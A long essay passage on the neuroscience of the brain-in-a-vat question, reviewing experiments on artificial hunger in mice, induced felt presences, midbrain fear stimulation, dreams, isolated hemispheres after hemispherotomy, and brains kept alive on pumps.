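Artificial hunger did make the insula's brief responses to food cues resemble those of a hungry animal. In Livneh's earlier *Homeostatic circuits selectively gate food cue responses in insular cortex*, these responses disappeared when mice were full and returned when the researchers activated the AgRP neurons, whose signals reach the insula through the thalamus and the amygdala. But in the 2020 experiments, a cue during real hunger moved the insula's activity from the hungry pattern towards the full one, while in artificial hunger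 the activity started at the full pattern and moved beyond it.

This difference is not evidence against input substitution, because the light replaced only one of the body's signals while the others still indicated a full stomach. A better test would replace them all, so that the signals from the blood, the gut nerves and the AgRP neurons all indicated hunger. If the insula still showed the pattern of a full animal, that would be surprising and a problem for input substitution.

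It is also unclear whether the difference made the mice feel less hungry. Prilutski and Livneh (2022), in *Physiological needs*, argue that the insula's slow activity tracks the state of the body independently of behaviour or subjective experience. If they are right, insula activity typical of a full mouse doesn't show that the mouse feels full.

### From eating to feeling

A mouse may eat without being hungry, just as people eat dessert after a large dinner. When researchers switch on a mouse's AgRP neurons with no food around, it may dig, groom itself and bury marbles.

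Siemian's team therefore trained mice to report their state. A mouse got sugar pellets by pressing one lever after 22 hours without food and the other after one hour. The 35 mice needed an average of 60 sessions to do this reliably. In the tests both levers gave pellets, so a mouse's choice depended on whether its condition was more like the 22-hour state or the one-hour state. The researchers then switched groups of cells on or off, including two in the neighbouring lateral hypothalamus that they identified by the cells' chemical messengers.

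| Cells and state of the mouse | Eating | Lever choice |
|---|---|---|
| AgRP neurons on, mouse full | more | "no food for 22 hours" |
| AgRP neurons off, mouse hungry | less | no significant change |
| Lateral cells that use GABA on, mouse full | more | no significant change |
| Lateral cells that use glutamate on, mouse hungry | less | fewer presses on the "22 hours" lever |

When 20 light pulses a second activated the AgRP neurons of six full mice, more than 80% of their presses were on the lever they had learned to press after 22 hours without food. Activating GABA neurons in the lateral hypothalamus also makes mice eat, but it didn't have this effect, so the lever choice isn't just a by-product of wanting to eat. Some appetite-suppressing drugs, such as phentermine, didn't significantly change the choice.

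Silencing the AgRP neurons of hungry mice did not change their reports of hunger, so the brain must have other ways of registering a lack of food. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, destroying these neurons in newborn mice hardly affects feeding, but adult mice that lose them starve.

The lever choices show that the light produces an internal state that mice treat as similar to a long fast, but not that the state feels like anything. An engineer could build a robot that pressed one lever when its battery was low and another when it was full, and few people would think the robot felt hungry. Siemian and colleagues call hunger in rodents an "inferred motivational state".

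The inference is stronger for substances that affect both mice and people, because people can say what they feel. Ghrelin changed the choices of Siemian's mice, and volunteers who receive it through a drip eat more and rate themselves hungrier than when they receive salt water. Liraglutide, a weight-loss drug that imitates a gut hormone, also changed the mice's choices. People who take it or the newer, related drug semaglutide commonly report less hunger, and often fewer intrusive thoughts about food. These drugs seem to reduce appetite largely by acting on receptors in the brainstem and hypothalamus.

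Betley and colleagues note that humans have the same AgRP circuits, so ghrelin may make people hungry partly through the cells that the light switched on in mice. But ghrelin also acts on other parts of the brain and makes the stomach empty faster. The volunteers' ratings therefore show that a ghrelin drip can make people feel hungry, but not that AgRP neurons could do so without help from the rest of the body.

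## The feeling of being pursued, produced without a pursuer

Someone running from an attacker usually perceives their surroundings, has a racing heart, feels an urge to get away and believes that somebody is behind them. A device that simulated pursuit for a brain without a body might have to supply all four, or it might supply one and the brain would add the others. Surgeons and experimenters have produced some of these parts separately, and the sleeping brain produces most of them together in dreams.

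### A shadow that copies its owner

In 2006, Shahar Arzy, Olaf Blanke and their colleagues in Geneva were using implanted electrodes to find where a 22-year-old woman's epileptic seizures began. When they passed a current through her left temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear that combines signals from the body and helps distinguish oneself from others, she felt that someone was behind her. Live Science's *Creepy Experiment Exposes Paranoia and Sense of Alien Control* reports that she called him a "shadow" who neither spoke nor moved, and that she had no history of psychiatric illness. Yong (2014), in *It’s Behind You! Robot Creates Feeling of Ghostly Presence*, adds that she turned round to look and that the shadow returned whenever the team stimulated the same place. She wasn't convinced when they told her he wasn't real.

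The shadow took the same postures she did. When she lay down, he lay down, and when she sat hugging her knees, he sat and clasped her in his arms, which she found unpleasant. When she tried to read a card, she said that "he wants to take the card". *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self* (Vehar, Potheegadoo and Blanke, 2022) argues that the current disturbed the way her brain combined movement with bodily sensation, and that the shadow was her own body, experienced as a second person.

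Stimulation through one electrode therefore made her experience a person with a location, a posture and intentions, and her conviction persisted even though she knew about the electrode. But he didn't chase her, and the reports don't mention any wish to run. Blanke himself pointed out that this was only one patient.

A felt presence need not be frightening. Vehar and colleagues cite a man who felt somebody standing beside him as a seizure began, and believed that God was about to take him home and that he had nothing to fear. The Psychologist describes "Third Man" experiences, in which mountaineers, polar explorers and survivors of accidents feel a companion who sometimes seems to lead them to safety. To create the feeling of being pursued, a simulator would therefore have to produce a sense of threat as well as a presence.

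### A touch that arrives late

Blanke's team then tried to make healthy people feel a presence without touching their brains. A blindfolded volunteer put an index finger into a device in front of them and moved it around, while a robot behind them copied the movements and poked their back. Scientific American's *This Robot Messes with Your Brain Until You Feel a “Ghostly Presence”* reports that when the robot moved in sync with the finger, the volunteers felt as if they were reaching forward and touching their own backs. When the robot lagged by half a second, many felt that somebody else was touching them, and two were so disturbed that they asked to stop.

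Yong reports that five volunteers felt a person standing behind them, although they had all seen the robots. The team also asked people to imagine throwing a ball at the far wall and to hold down a button while it was in the air. Those who felt a presence held the button longer, as if they had drifted backwards and the wall were further away.

The effect is real but usually mild. Albert, Potheegadoo and colleagues (2024), in *Numerosity estimation of virtual humans as a digital-robotic marker for hallucinations*, tested 28 healthy people, whose ratings for the presence varied widely but averaged 2.29 with the delay and 1.50 without it. Because volunteers may say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, the researchers added a less obvious measure. After half a minute with the robot, each volunteer saw between five and eight virtual people for a fifth of a second and guessed how many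 there were. People generally guess too high, and they overestimated more after the delayed touches. The delay made no such difference for objects. *Presence Hallucination Induction through Robotically Mediated Somatomotor Conflicts* (2026) pooled 25 of these experiments, with 561 participants, and found a medium-sized effect, which was stronger in people with schizotypal traits (mild versions of some features of schizophrenia).

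Von Holst's experiment with the fly suggests a likely explanation. The brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict the touch that will follow. If the touch comes late, the prediction fails, and the brain may attribute the touch to someone else. The pooled analysis complicates this a little, because the feeling of a presence didn't seem to depend strongly on people losing their sense of control over the movement. It was more closely linked to feeling passive.

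Every signal in these experiments came from a real finger and real skin, and only the timing was false. The builders of a vat could therefore produce the feeling of a presence by accident. If their simulator took half a second to work out what the brain's hand should feel, the brain might sense strangers around it. The builders would need to know how much delay a brain tolerates. Experiments with Parkinson's patients varied the lag from zero to half a second, in steps of a tenth of a second, and found that the effect depended on how long the lag was.

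### Terror from the midbrain

Electrically stimulating the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain, seems to produce a feeling of threat. This sleeve of tissue around the midbrain's narrow fluid channel organises defensive reactions such as freezing, fleeing and fighting. When surgeons stimulate its upper (dorsal) part, people report terror or a feeling of impending death and a desire to flee, along with palpitations, a flushed face and neck, and breathing that stops or races, according to *Role of the dorsal periaqueductal gray in posttraumatic stress disorder* (Brandão and Lovick, 2019). These effects closely resemble a panic attack, according to *Panic Disorder*. The emotion depends on the exact site. In patients whom the surgeon Blaine Nashold and his colleagues studied in the 1960s, a current in one part caused fear and a feeling of choking, while a current slightly lower caused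 strong emotions that included aggression, according to *Stimulation of the Midbrain Periaqueductal Gray Modulates Preinspiratory Neurons*.

*Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2024) quotes a patient as saying that something horrible was coming and that "somebody is now chasing me, I am trying to escape from him". Of the experiences reported from electrical stimulation, this is the closest to being pursued. But it is a single remark from an operation for severe pain, and the paper doesn't report what the surgeon had asked or whether the same current produced the experience again. The current may have produced the experience of a pursuer directly, or it may have produced terror and an urge to run, which the patient naturally described as being chased. Sjöberg similarly suspects that patients mistake new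 mental events for memories.

Kim's team made rats flee when nothing was chasing them. The rats left a nest to fetch food pellets from an open arena, and sometimes a robot predator surged at them. The researchers recorded 94 cells in the dorsal periaqueductal gray, and 22 of them fired faster only when the robot approached. The researchers then used light to switch on cells in this area for two seconds when there was no robot. All nine rats with light-sensitive cells ran back to the nest without the pellet, even when it was only 25 centimetres from the nest. Four control rats did not respond to the light.

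The rats ran home rather than running blindly, so although the light created the urgency, their destination was a place in the real arena. A brain in a vat would need a simulated place to run to, or at least a memory of one.

The signal also travelled up to the amygdala, which is important for fear. Some cells there responded to both the light and the robot, and those that fired most during the light tended to fire most at the robot. In the same laboratory's earlier work, stimulating the dorsal periaqueductal gray made rats flee only if the amygdala was intact, whereas stimulating the amygdala made them flee even if the periaqueductal gray was damaged. Kim and colleagues suggest that the fear that patients report may arise when the midbrain signal reaches the amygdala.

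Flight alone is weak evidence of fear, though. Brandão and Lovick note that animals can still produce a coordinated defensive reaction after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain. Physiologists called this reaction "sham rage" because they doubted that any feeling went with it. Animals with intact brains do learn tasks that turn the current off, which suggests that they dislike it. A single stimulation also left rats more anxious for at least two weeks, so a simulated fright could change how the brain responded to the next one.

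Electric current in this area doesn't always cause fear. In *Stimulation of the human periaqueductal gray induces threat bradycardia*, Klaassen, de Voogd and colleagues (2026) tested a 53-year-old man who had received an electrode there eight years earlier to treat pain in his arm. During that operation, the test current had given him a pleasant, warm feeling in the arm. The researchers showed him two faces, one meaning that he might receive an electric shock at any moment and the other that he was safe. They compared his heart rate for the two faces because people's hearts often slow while they wait for something bad, as do the hearts of animals that freeze in response to a threat.

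| Where the current went | Threat minus safety, current off | Threat minus safety, current on |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the periaqueductal gray | +0.45 beats a minute | −4.17 beats a minute |
| At its border (control) | −0.66 | −4.80 |

The first change was statistically significant and the second narrowly missed significance, but the two didn't differ significantly from each other. The current at the border may have spread inwards. The run with the current on always came second, so practice could explain part of the change. Most of the difference in the first session arose because the current made his heart beat faster at the safe face, while it slowed about as much at the threatening face as it did without the current.

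More importantly here, he rated his fear as low throughout. The current was weak, and his doctors had chosen the spot because it relieved his pain, so the result doesn't contradict the reports of terror. But it suggests that an artificial signal can change the body's response to danger without making the person feel more afraid.

### Chased by a red circle

The opposite approach is to leave the brain alone and supply a scene. In *When Fear Is Near* (2007), Dean Mobbs and his colleagues had 14 volunteers lie in a brain scanner and steer a blue triangle round a maze on a screen. A grey circle wandered about, then flashed red and began to chase the triangle. If it caught the triangle, the volunteer received one or three electric shocks to the hand, and knew in advance how many. In the comparison condition, volunteers copied the movements of an earlier chase with no threat of a shock.

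While the circle was far away, activity was higher in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps weigh options. As the circle closed in, activity shifted to the periaqueductal gray, most strongly when being caught meant three shocks. People who later reported more dread of capture, or less confidence in escaping, showed more activity there. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* describes a follow-up in which people made more steering errors and reported the most panic as capture became imminent.

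Later experiments support the midbrain part of this better than the prefrontal part. *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals* also found more activity in the brainstem as a threat approached, but no area that became more active as it moved away. *Towards a neuroscience-based theory of personality* had people flee from a dot along a virtual runway, with or without a risk of shocks. Midbrain activity was greatest when the threat came closest and shocks were possible, but the difference from the shock-free chases was only a trend.

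None of the volunteers thought a red circle was a person, and the maze was a grid of black and white squares. A crude scene may therefore be enough for a simulator, provided that something in it really can hurt. It is less clear that these volunteers felt pursued as someone might on a dark street. They were playing a game in which they could get painful shocks, and they knew that the experimenters had limited those shocks.

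### Chased while asleep

Dreamers often experience a full scene and believe it is real. In a survey that Tore Nielsen and his colleagues published in 2003, about 82% of 1,181 Canadian university students said they had dreamed of being chased at least once, making it the most common of the 55 themes listed. Chases make up a much smaller share of dreams overall.

Little of this comes from the senses. During rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, the brain responds weakly to sights and sounds, and the brainstem blocks commands to most of the muscles. Some signals still get through. In a 1958 experiment, William Dement and Edward Wolpert sprayed cold water on sleepers' skin during REM sleep and then woke them, and water appeared in 42% of the dreams. A tone appeared in only 9%. But no signal from outside the brain supplies the attacker, the street or the sound of running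 feet.

The running is especially informative because the dreamer's legs are still. In 2011, Marie-Thérèse Saurat and her colleagues collected dreams over six weeks from ten people paralysed by a spinal cord injury and five who had been paraplegic since birth and had never walked. Nine of the ten, and all five born paraplegic, dreamed of moving their legs at will, and running was among the movements they described. The five had seen other people run, and most could move their arms, so their brains had some related experience to draw on. Still, a feeling of running evidently doesn't require signals from legs that have run.

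Electrodes occasionally produce something similar in people who are awake. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* reports that a man described green pasture all around him while a current flowed through his amygdala. He longed to go there and said he could "feel the mist". Many of his scenes didn't come from his own past. A current at one point can therefore prompt the brain to build a whole scene, but this man's scenes were happy, and nobody knows how to choose which scene a current will produce.

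For those who hold the brainbound view, dreams are the best ordinary evidence that a brain can produce an experience of pursuit largely by itself. Noë, an enactivist, argues that dream scenes are less stable and detailed than waking ones, which may mean that steady perception needs a world to look at. A nightmare also isn't fear without a body, because the heart and breathing become irregular in REM sleep and signals from both still reach the brain. Dreams are also a poor model for a device that has to produce one particular experience, because the sleeper's own brain generates the story.

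### Whether fear needs the body

Scientific American's *The Fear Factor*, a report on Mobbs's maze, opened with the American philosopher and psychologist William James and suggested that the scans might prove him right. James held that when we meet a bear, we are "afraid because we tremble", not the other way round. In his view, the sight of the bear changes the body directly, and fear is the feeling of those changes. The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar view in 1885, a year after James, so psychologists call it the James–Lange theory. The scans don't test the theory, because they showed which brain areas were active, not whether signals from the heart or muscles had made anyone afraid.

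James asked his readers to imagine strong fear and then subtract the quickened heartbeat, the shallow breathing and the weakened limbs. He thought that only a cold judgement of danger would remain. If he was right, a brain in a vat that saw a simulated attacker but received no signals from a simulated heart would know that it should run but feel little. His theory still allows simulated signals to produce fear, because the brain needs to receive the signals of a racing heart, and an artificial heart or a computer could send them.

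Damasio's doubts about the brain in a vat concerned signals from the body, but he allowed that the brain could bypass the body. In what he called the body loop, the brain changes the body through nerves and hormones, then registers the change. In the "as if" loop, the brain areas that would have triggered the change act directly on the areas that map the body, which behave as if the change had happened. A brain without a body could in principle use the second loop. Damasio thought that the brain learns to do this by experiencing real bodily changes, and he doubted that the "as if" loop would feel quite the same.

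People with spinal cord injuries offer a partial test. In a 1966 study, George Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paraplegic, interviewed 25 men with such injuries. They said their fear and anger had weakened since the injury, and the weakening was greater in men injured higher in the spine. Their sentimental feelings had often grown stronger. One man had been out fishing when his boat began to sink. He knew he was in danger and was afraid, but he didn't feel the trapped panic he would once have felt. Another described his anger since the injury as "a mental kind of anger".

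Later researchers mostly failed to confirm this. In 1988, Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher compared people with spinal cord injuries with other wheelchair users and with people who had no disability. Those with spinal injuries still described intense emotions, and many said their fear was stronger than before. In 1991, Bob Bermond and his colleagues questioned 37 patients and found no general weakening of feeling, even among those who had lost the most sensation. Hohmann's men were comparing their feelings with years-old memories, and their interviewer had his own theory and was injured himself. Age and a quieter life might also have dulled their emotions. But the later studies also relied on memory, so they can't rule out a modest effect.

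After a complete cut through the spinal cord at the neck, the brain still receives many signals from the body. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart and gut, the face flushes and tightens, and hormones arrive in the blood. Patients with this injury show that fear survives the loss of most signals from the limbs and trunk, but a brain in a vat with no simulated body would lose far more.

Bodily signals can also cause fear. In the 1920s the Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón injected 210 people with adrenaline, which makes the heart pound and the hands shake. Most reported only the physical effects, and most of the rest said they felt *as if* they were afraid, so a pounding heart was usually not enough to cause fear in people who had no reason to be afraid.

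Carbon dioxide works better. In 2013, Justin Feinstein and his colleagues gave air containing 35% carbon dioxide to three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides, including a woman known for showing no fear of snakes or haunted houses. All three panicked, compared with three of twelve healthy volunteers. Raised carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic, and the brain has its own sensors for this, so builders of a vat could try to cause the same panic by adding carbon dioxide to the fluid. The brain would probably feel that it was suffocating, which is terrifying but different from feeling pursued.

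The clearest test of the heart's role comes from mice. In 2023, Brian Hsueh, Karl Deisseroth and their colleagues made the heart muscle of mice sensitive to light and put a small light source over the chest to pace the heart without drugs or surgery on it. They raised the rate in bursts from roughly 660 beats a minute to 900. The paced mice spent less time in the exposed parts of a maze, and they pressed a lever for water less often when pressing carried a small risk of a shock. Pacing didn't change how often they pressed when there was no risk. They also didn't avoid a place where the researchers had paced their hearts, so a fast heartbeat by itself doesn't seem to have distressed them.

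The pacing activated the back of the insula, and when the researchers silenced that area, the mice behaved much less anxiously even though their hearts were still racing. This is what we would expect from input substitution, because the artificial change in the heart affected behaviour through the signals that reached the brain. Mice can't say whether they were afraid, so the researchers call the behaviour "anxiety-like".

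The results from the mice and from Marañón's patients both suggest that a racing heart adds to fear when there is already something to fear, and does little otherwise. If the same is true of a brain fleeing a simulated attacker, the builders should speed up its simulated heart only once the attacker has appeared. If they left out the heart altogether, the brain might well still be frightened, but perhaps more in the way the man in the sinking boat was.

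## Brains cut off from the body

If a brain without a body can't be conscious, the artificial signals that make people feel touch, pain or a shadowy presence would produce no experience in it. Surgeons and physiologists have separated large pieces of brain from the body, some to treat epilepsy, some to study sleep and others to see how long brain tissue can survive. Their results show fairly well what keeps a brain awake.

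### Awareness with nothing going in or out

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked whether brain tissue could be conscious with no nerve signals entering or leaving it. They call such a case an island of awareness. Its experiences would not be shaped by the senses or the body, and it could not express them.

Some patients' brains come close to being cut off from the body. A stroke in the brainstem can cause locked-in syndrome, in which people lose control of nearly all their muscles but remain conscious and can communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. At some doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from the senses and the body's interior well enough for surgery, yet patients may still have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences.

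Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome comes even closer to cutting the brain off from the body, because it mostly damages nerves outside the brain. In the worst cases, patients can't move even their eyes and have lost much of their sensation. Doctors may mistake the condition for brain death, although scans show nothing wrong with the brain. Many patients report vivid dreams and intense hallucinations while they can still communicate, and some who recover remember being vividly conscious when they were completely paralysed.

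A brain can lose most of its nerve signals and stay conscious, at least for a while. The hallucinations suggest that its experience changes a great deal, so the builders of a vat would have a reason to supply good signals. But these patients never quite lose all sensation, and their blood still carries hormones from the body. The evidence that they were conscious also comes only from what they could communicate early in the illness or after it.

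An island of awareness would challenge the enactive view more directly than a brain in a working vat, because nobody could call its surroundings a substitute body. But input substitution doesn't require islands to exist, because a brain receiving artificial signals might be conscious even if one receiving nothing were not.

### Half a brain left in the skull

Surgeons may already have created islands of awareness without meaning to. Hemispherotomy is an operation, done mostly on children, for severe epilepsy that starts in one damaged hemisphere and doesn't respond to drugs. Surgeons cut that hemisphere's connections to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem so that seizures can't spread, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. The disconnected hemisphere controls no muscles and receives no signals from the senses, except in some cases from the nose.

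The patients are clearly conscious, because the connected hemisphere is enough for that. They could not report any experience the isolated hemisphere might have, because the hemisphere that speaks has no connection to it. In Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, the epilepsy researcher Theodor Rüber says he has always imagined that any experience there would be like dreaming.

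In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, looked for signs of awareness in the disconnected cortex of ten children. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and the rear part of one in the other three. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They compared recordings of the awake children from the year before surgery with recordings from seven months to three years after it.

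After the operation, slow waves, at fewer than two cycles a second, grew stronger over the isolated cortex in all ten children. Such waves are typical of deep sleep, when neurons across the cortex repeatedly fall silent together for a fraction of a second. Slow waves didn't change significantly over the connected hemisphere, although it had also lost its links to the other hemisphere. The increase therefore probably came from losing signals from deeper parts of the brain.

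The researchers also calculated the spectral exponent, which describes how an EEG's power is divided between slow and fast activity. Power, *P*, generally falls as frequency, *f*, rises, roughly as

P(f) = c × f^β

where *c* reflects the overall strength of the signal and β, the spectral exponent, is negative. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope β. If β is −2, activity at 10 cycles a second has a hundredth of the power of activity at one cycle a second, and if β is −3, it has a thousandth. A more negative exponent means that slow activity dominates more. The exponent is useful for damaged brains because a shrunken hemisphere may produce a weaker signal at every frequency, which lowers *c* but leaves the slope alone.

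The exponent is a better guide to consciousness than behaviour is. It works even for people who are conscious but can't respond, such as those who are locked in or dreaming under ketamine. To interpret the children's values, Colombo's team compared them with those of 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during an EEG.

| Cortex of the awake patients | Closest state in the healthy children |
|---|---|
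| Connected hemisphere, before and after surgery | awake |
| Diseased cortex, before surgery | between waking and the lightest sleep |
| The same cortex after surgery isolated it | between moderate and the deepest sleep |

Nine of the ten isolated cortices fell outside the waking range, and the tenth was at its edge. The isolated cortex also differed from a sleeping one. It had no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus generates, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of real sleep.

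Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. That is the most likely reading, but slow waves are not a certain sign of unconsciousness. In a large survey, people in the deepest stage of ordinary sleep reported having an experience about 30% of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can be awake and conscious while slow waves dominate their EEG. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small patch of wakeful activity.

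The one recent recording from inside such tissue suggests even less activity than the scalp recordings do. Doctors placed electrodes in an isolated part of a patient's frontal lobe and found slow waves and, in one place, burst suppression, in which long silences separate short bursts of activity. This pattern otherwise appears in very deep anaesthesia and coma.

### Why scans of the same tissue look normal

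Functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen, gives a different impression of the isolated hemisphere. When a healthy person lies still in a scanner, activity in certain areas far apart in the brain rises and falls together. Researchers call each such group of areas a network. One network, the default mode network, is more active when people daydream or think about themselves.

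In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) scanned two boys about three years after the operation. Activity in the two hemispheres no longer rose and fell together, confirming that the surgeons had separated them. Blood flow in the isolated hemisphere was well below normal, but its networks for seeing, hearing and moving were still recognisable, as was the default mode network.

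In a larger study, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy. The isolated hemisphere was often too damaged to analyse, so they could analyse it in only eight people. In those eight, activity at the back and front of the default mode network still rose and fell together as strongly as in healthy volunteers. In healthy people, some areas outside the network become less active when the network becomes more active, but this opposition was much weaker in the isolated hemispheres. Bauer and colleagues think that if these hemispheres are conscious, the weaker opposition suggests a lower level of consciousness than in someone awake.

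The EEG and the scans don't conflict, because they measure activity at very different speeds. Bauer's team kept only cycles lasting about 12 to 110 seconds, while the EEG analysis covered waves lasting from a twentieth of a second to two seconds. Suppose two areas of isolated cortex both fall silent about once a second, and over half a minute both become slightly more active and then slightly less. The EEG would show the slow waves of deep sleep, while the scanner would show a network. The operation on the two boys left the main bundles of fibres within the hemisphere uncut, and these are probably enough to keep activity in its areas rising and falling together.

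Networks like these also persist in healthy people during deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so finding one doesn't show that a person is awake. Bauer's team accepts this but regards the default mode network as necessary for consciousness. That is also doubtful, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences.

Scans are also less reliable here because the two hemispheres share blood circulation. In one of the boys, the isolated cortex seemed to be connected to the cerebellum, although surgeons had cut every route between them. The apparent connection disappeared when the researchers subtracted the signal from a large vein at the top of the head.

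Blauwblomme's team also tried to measure how conscious one boy's isolated hemisphere was, using a computer program trained on scans of 45 adults with severe brain damage. Some were in a vegetative state and others were minimally conscious (they showed some signs of awareness). The program gave the isolated hemisphere a 65% chance of belonging with the minimally conscious patients and the healthy hemisphere a 96% chance. But the boy went to an ordinary high school and spoke three languages, so "minimally conscious" was a poor description of his healthy hemisphere. Neither of the program's two categories fitted him, which makes the 65% hard to interpret. The EEG is better evidence because it records electrical activity directly and is fast enough to show neurons falling silent.

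### Why half a brain is a poor model of a whole one

A brain in a vat might be conscious even if an isolated hemisphere isn't. In Colombo's patients, the hemisphere had formed abnormally or been injured around birth, and its EEG was already a little slow before the operation. It had also lost the brainstem and thalamus, which a whole brain would keep. Nobody fed it any signals, so these cases don't show what artificial signals would do.

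It did keep the body's blood, with its hormones and glucose. Those supplies evidently aren't enough to keep cortex awake.

Healthy cortex also seems to produce slow waves when it is disconnected from the rest of the brain. In animal experiments, an isolated slab of cortex measuring 10 by 6 millimetres was mostly silent, with a burst of activity every 10 to 30 seconds. A slab of 30 by 20 millimetres had enough internal connections to produce waves about once a second, much like those of dreamless sleep. Massimini calls this pattern the "default state" of disconnected cortex.

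Bayne and colleagues distinguish two ways the brainstem and thalamus might matter to consciousness, much as Block distinguishes the causes of an experience from what constitutes it. If these structures merely put the cortex into an excitable state, electrical or chemical stimulation could take their place, and an isolated hemisphere might wake up. If their activity is part of what consciousness consists of, stimulating the cortex alone would never be enough. A whole brain in a vat could be conscious in either case, since it would have its own brainstem.

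### Two cuts through a cat's brainstem

In the 1930s the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the midbrain of healthy cats, which separated the front of the brain from everything below and left it connected only to sight and smell. The EEG then resembled that of a sleeping animal (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022, *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*). When Bremer cut between the brain and the spinal cord instead, the EEG showed normal cycles of sleeping and waking. He concluded that the brain needs a flow of sensory signals to stay awake. If he was right, a brain without a body would sleep until it received simulated signals.

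In the late 1950s Cesira Batini, Giuseppe Moruzzi and their colleagues made a cut slightly lower than Bremer's, through the middle of the pons, the part of the brainstem below the midbrain. The cut was just in front of where the nerves from the face enter, so these cats too were left with only sight and smell. Yet their EEG was mostly that of an awake animal. When the researchers made another cut further forward, the cats fell into a coma.

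Sight and smell were intact after either cut, so a lack of sensory signals couldn't explain Bremer's result. The cuts differed by a small amount of tissue in the upper pons, which stayed attached to the rest of the brain in Batini's cats. Strokes that cause coma in people often damage the same region. Grady and colleagues report that nobody has yet identified which cells in this region are needed for wakefulness.

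The thalamus may matter less than physiologists used to think. After surgery to remove almost all of it, cats were awake and moving within three days, although their EEG took ten days to look normal.

*Pretrigeminal cat as an instrument for cerebral investigations* (Zernicki, 1971) describes what the isolated part of a cat's brain can do after a cut like Batini's. It stays awake continuously on the day of the operation, and afterwards it alternates between waking and sleep. It still focuses the eyes and moves them up and down to look at things. It can also learn to respond with the eyes to one visual stimulus and not to another. It receives no pain signals, so an experimenter can clamp the head in place without hurting the animal.

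These cats are perhaps the closest anyone has come to a healthy, awake brain cut off from its body. The vagus and the nerves from the face enter the brainstem below the cut, and signals from the spinal cord would have to cross it, so the front of the brain got no nerve signals from the heart, gut, skin or limbs. If Singer and Damasio are right that consciousness is based on feelings from the body's interior, these cats should either have been unconscious or have relied on signals carried in their blood. The cats had a waking EEG and could learn, which would count in favour of consciousness in an unresponsive patient but doesn't prove that the cats felt anything.

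The effect of Bremer's cut was also less permanent than he thought. Some animals with a severed midbrain regained waking rhythms over the following month. Most rats did so from the second day, according to *Cerveau isole and pretrigmental rats*. In cats with Bremer's cut, stimulating the basal forebrain, a region near the underside of the brain, produced a waking EEG, which suggests that an artificial signal can do at least part of the brainstem's job. The isolated human hemispheres showed no such recovery up to three years after surgery. Surgeons had separated them from most of the deeper structures that remained attached in the cats and rats, and one or more of those structures may allow the front of a brain to wake itself.

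### A pig's brain on a pump

In the cats and the children, a living body pumped blood to the isolated tissue. A brain in a vat would need a machine to do this. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and their colleagues at Yale took the brains of pigs that had been killed for food and, four hours after death, connected them to a system called BrainEx. For six hours it pumped a warm fluid through the arteries in pulses. The fluid contained nutrients, protective drugs and haemoglobin to carry oxygen.

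Even after the brains had gone four hours without oxygen, the fluid flowed through their smallest vessels again, and the vessels widened in response to a drug. The tissue used oxygen and glucose, and its immune cells reacted to a trigger for inflammation. Fewer cells had died than in untreated brains. Single neurons could still fire when the researchers tested them in slices cut from the brains afterwards. Most neuroscientists would have expected little to recover after four hours, because neurons usually start to die within minutes of losing their oxygen supply.

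The researchers found none of the coordinated activity across the brain that an EEG detects. They hadn't wanted any, and had anaesthetic ready in case it appeared. The fluid contained a drug that dampens the firing of neurons, which protects them from damage but would also tend to prevent coordinated activity. Bayne and colleagues point out that this drug might explain the lack of coordinated activity. Four hours without oxygen might also have destroyed something that such activity needs, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

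Other isolated brains have been active. Researchers have kept guinea pig brains alive at low temperatures, without drugs to block their activity, and found that signals still travelled along chains of neurons and could strengthen the connections between those neurons. In 1963 the neurosurgeon Robert White and his colleagues in Cleveland removed the brains of monkeys, connected them to the circulation of other monkeys, and recorded the removed brains' electrical activity.

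In 1970 White's team attached the heads of monkeys to the bodies of other monkeys, joining the blood vessels but not the spinal cords. The monkeys woke up within hours, followed people with their eyes, tried to chew food and bit when someone touched their mouths. They lived for between 6 and 36 hours. Each head kept its own brainstem, eyes, ears and face, so the brain still received signals from the head. But the monkeys behaved as if they were conscious even though their brains received no nerve signals from below the neck and depended on another animal's blood.

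More recent work shows that the composition of the blood matters. In 2024 a team in Guangzhou led by Xiaoshun He cut off the blood supply to pig brains for a time, then kept the brains on a pump. The brains recovered better and produced more electrical activity when the circuit included a working pig liver. The liver removes toxins from the blood and regulates its nutrients, so anyone building a vat for a brain would need either a liver or a machine that does the same job.

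In a 2023 study, Juan Pascual and his colleagues at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center avoided damage from lack of oxygen by keeping the brain alive throughout. They surgically separated the head's blood supply from the rest of the body's in anaesthetised pigs. A computer-controlled pump then took over the head's supply, reproducing the pressure, flow and pulse they had measured in each animal beforehand. For several hours, electrical activity on the surface of the brain and deep inside it stayed the same or nearly so, and pressure inside the skull, oxygen and temperature hardly changed.

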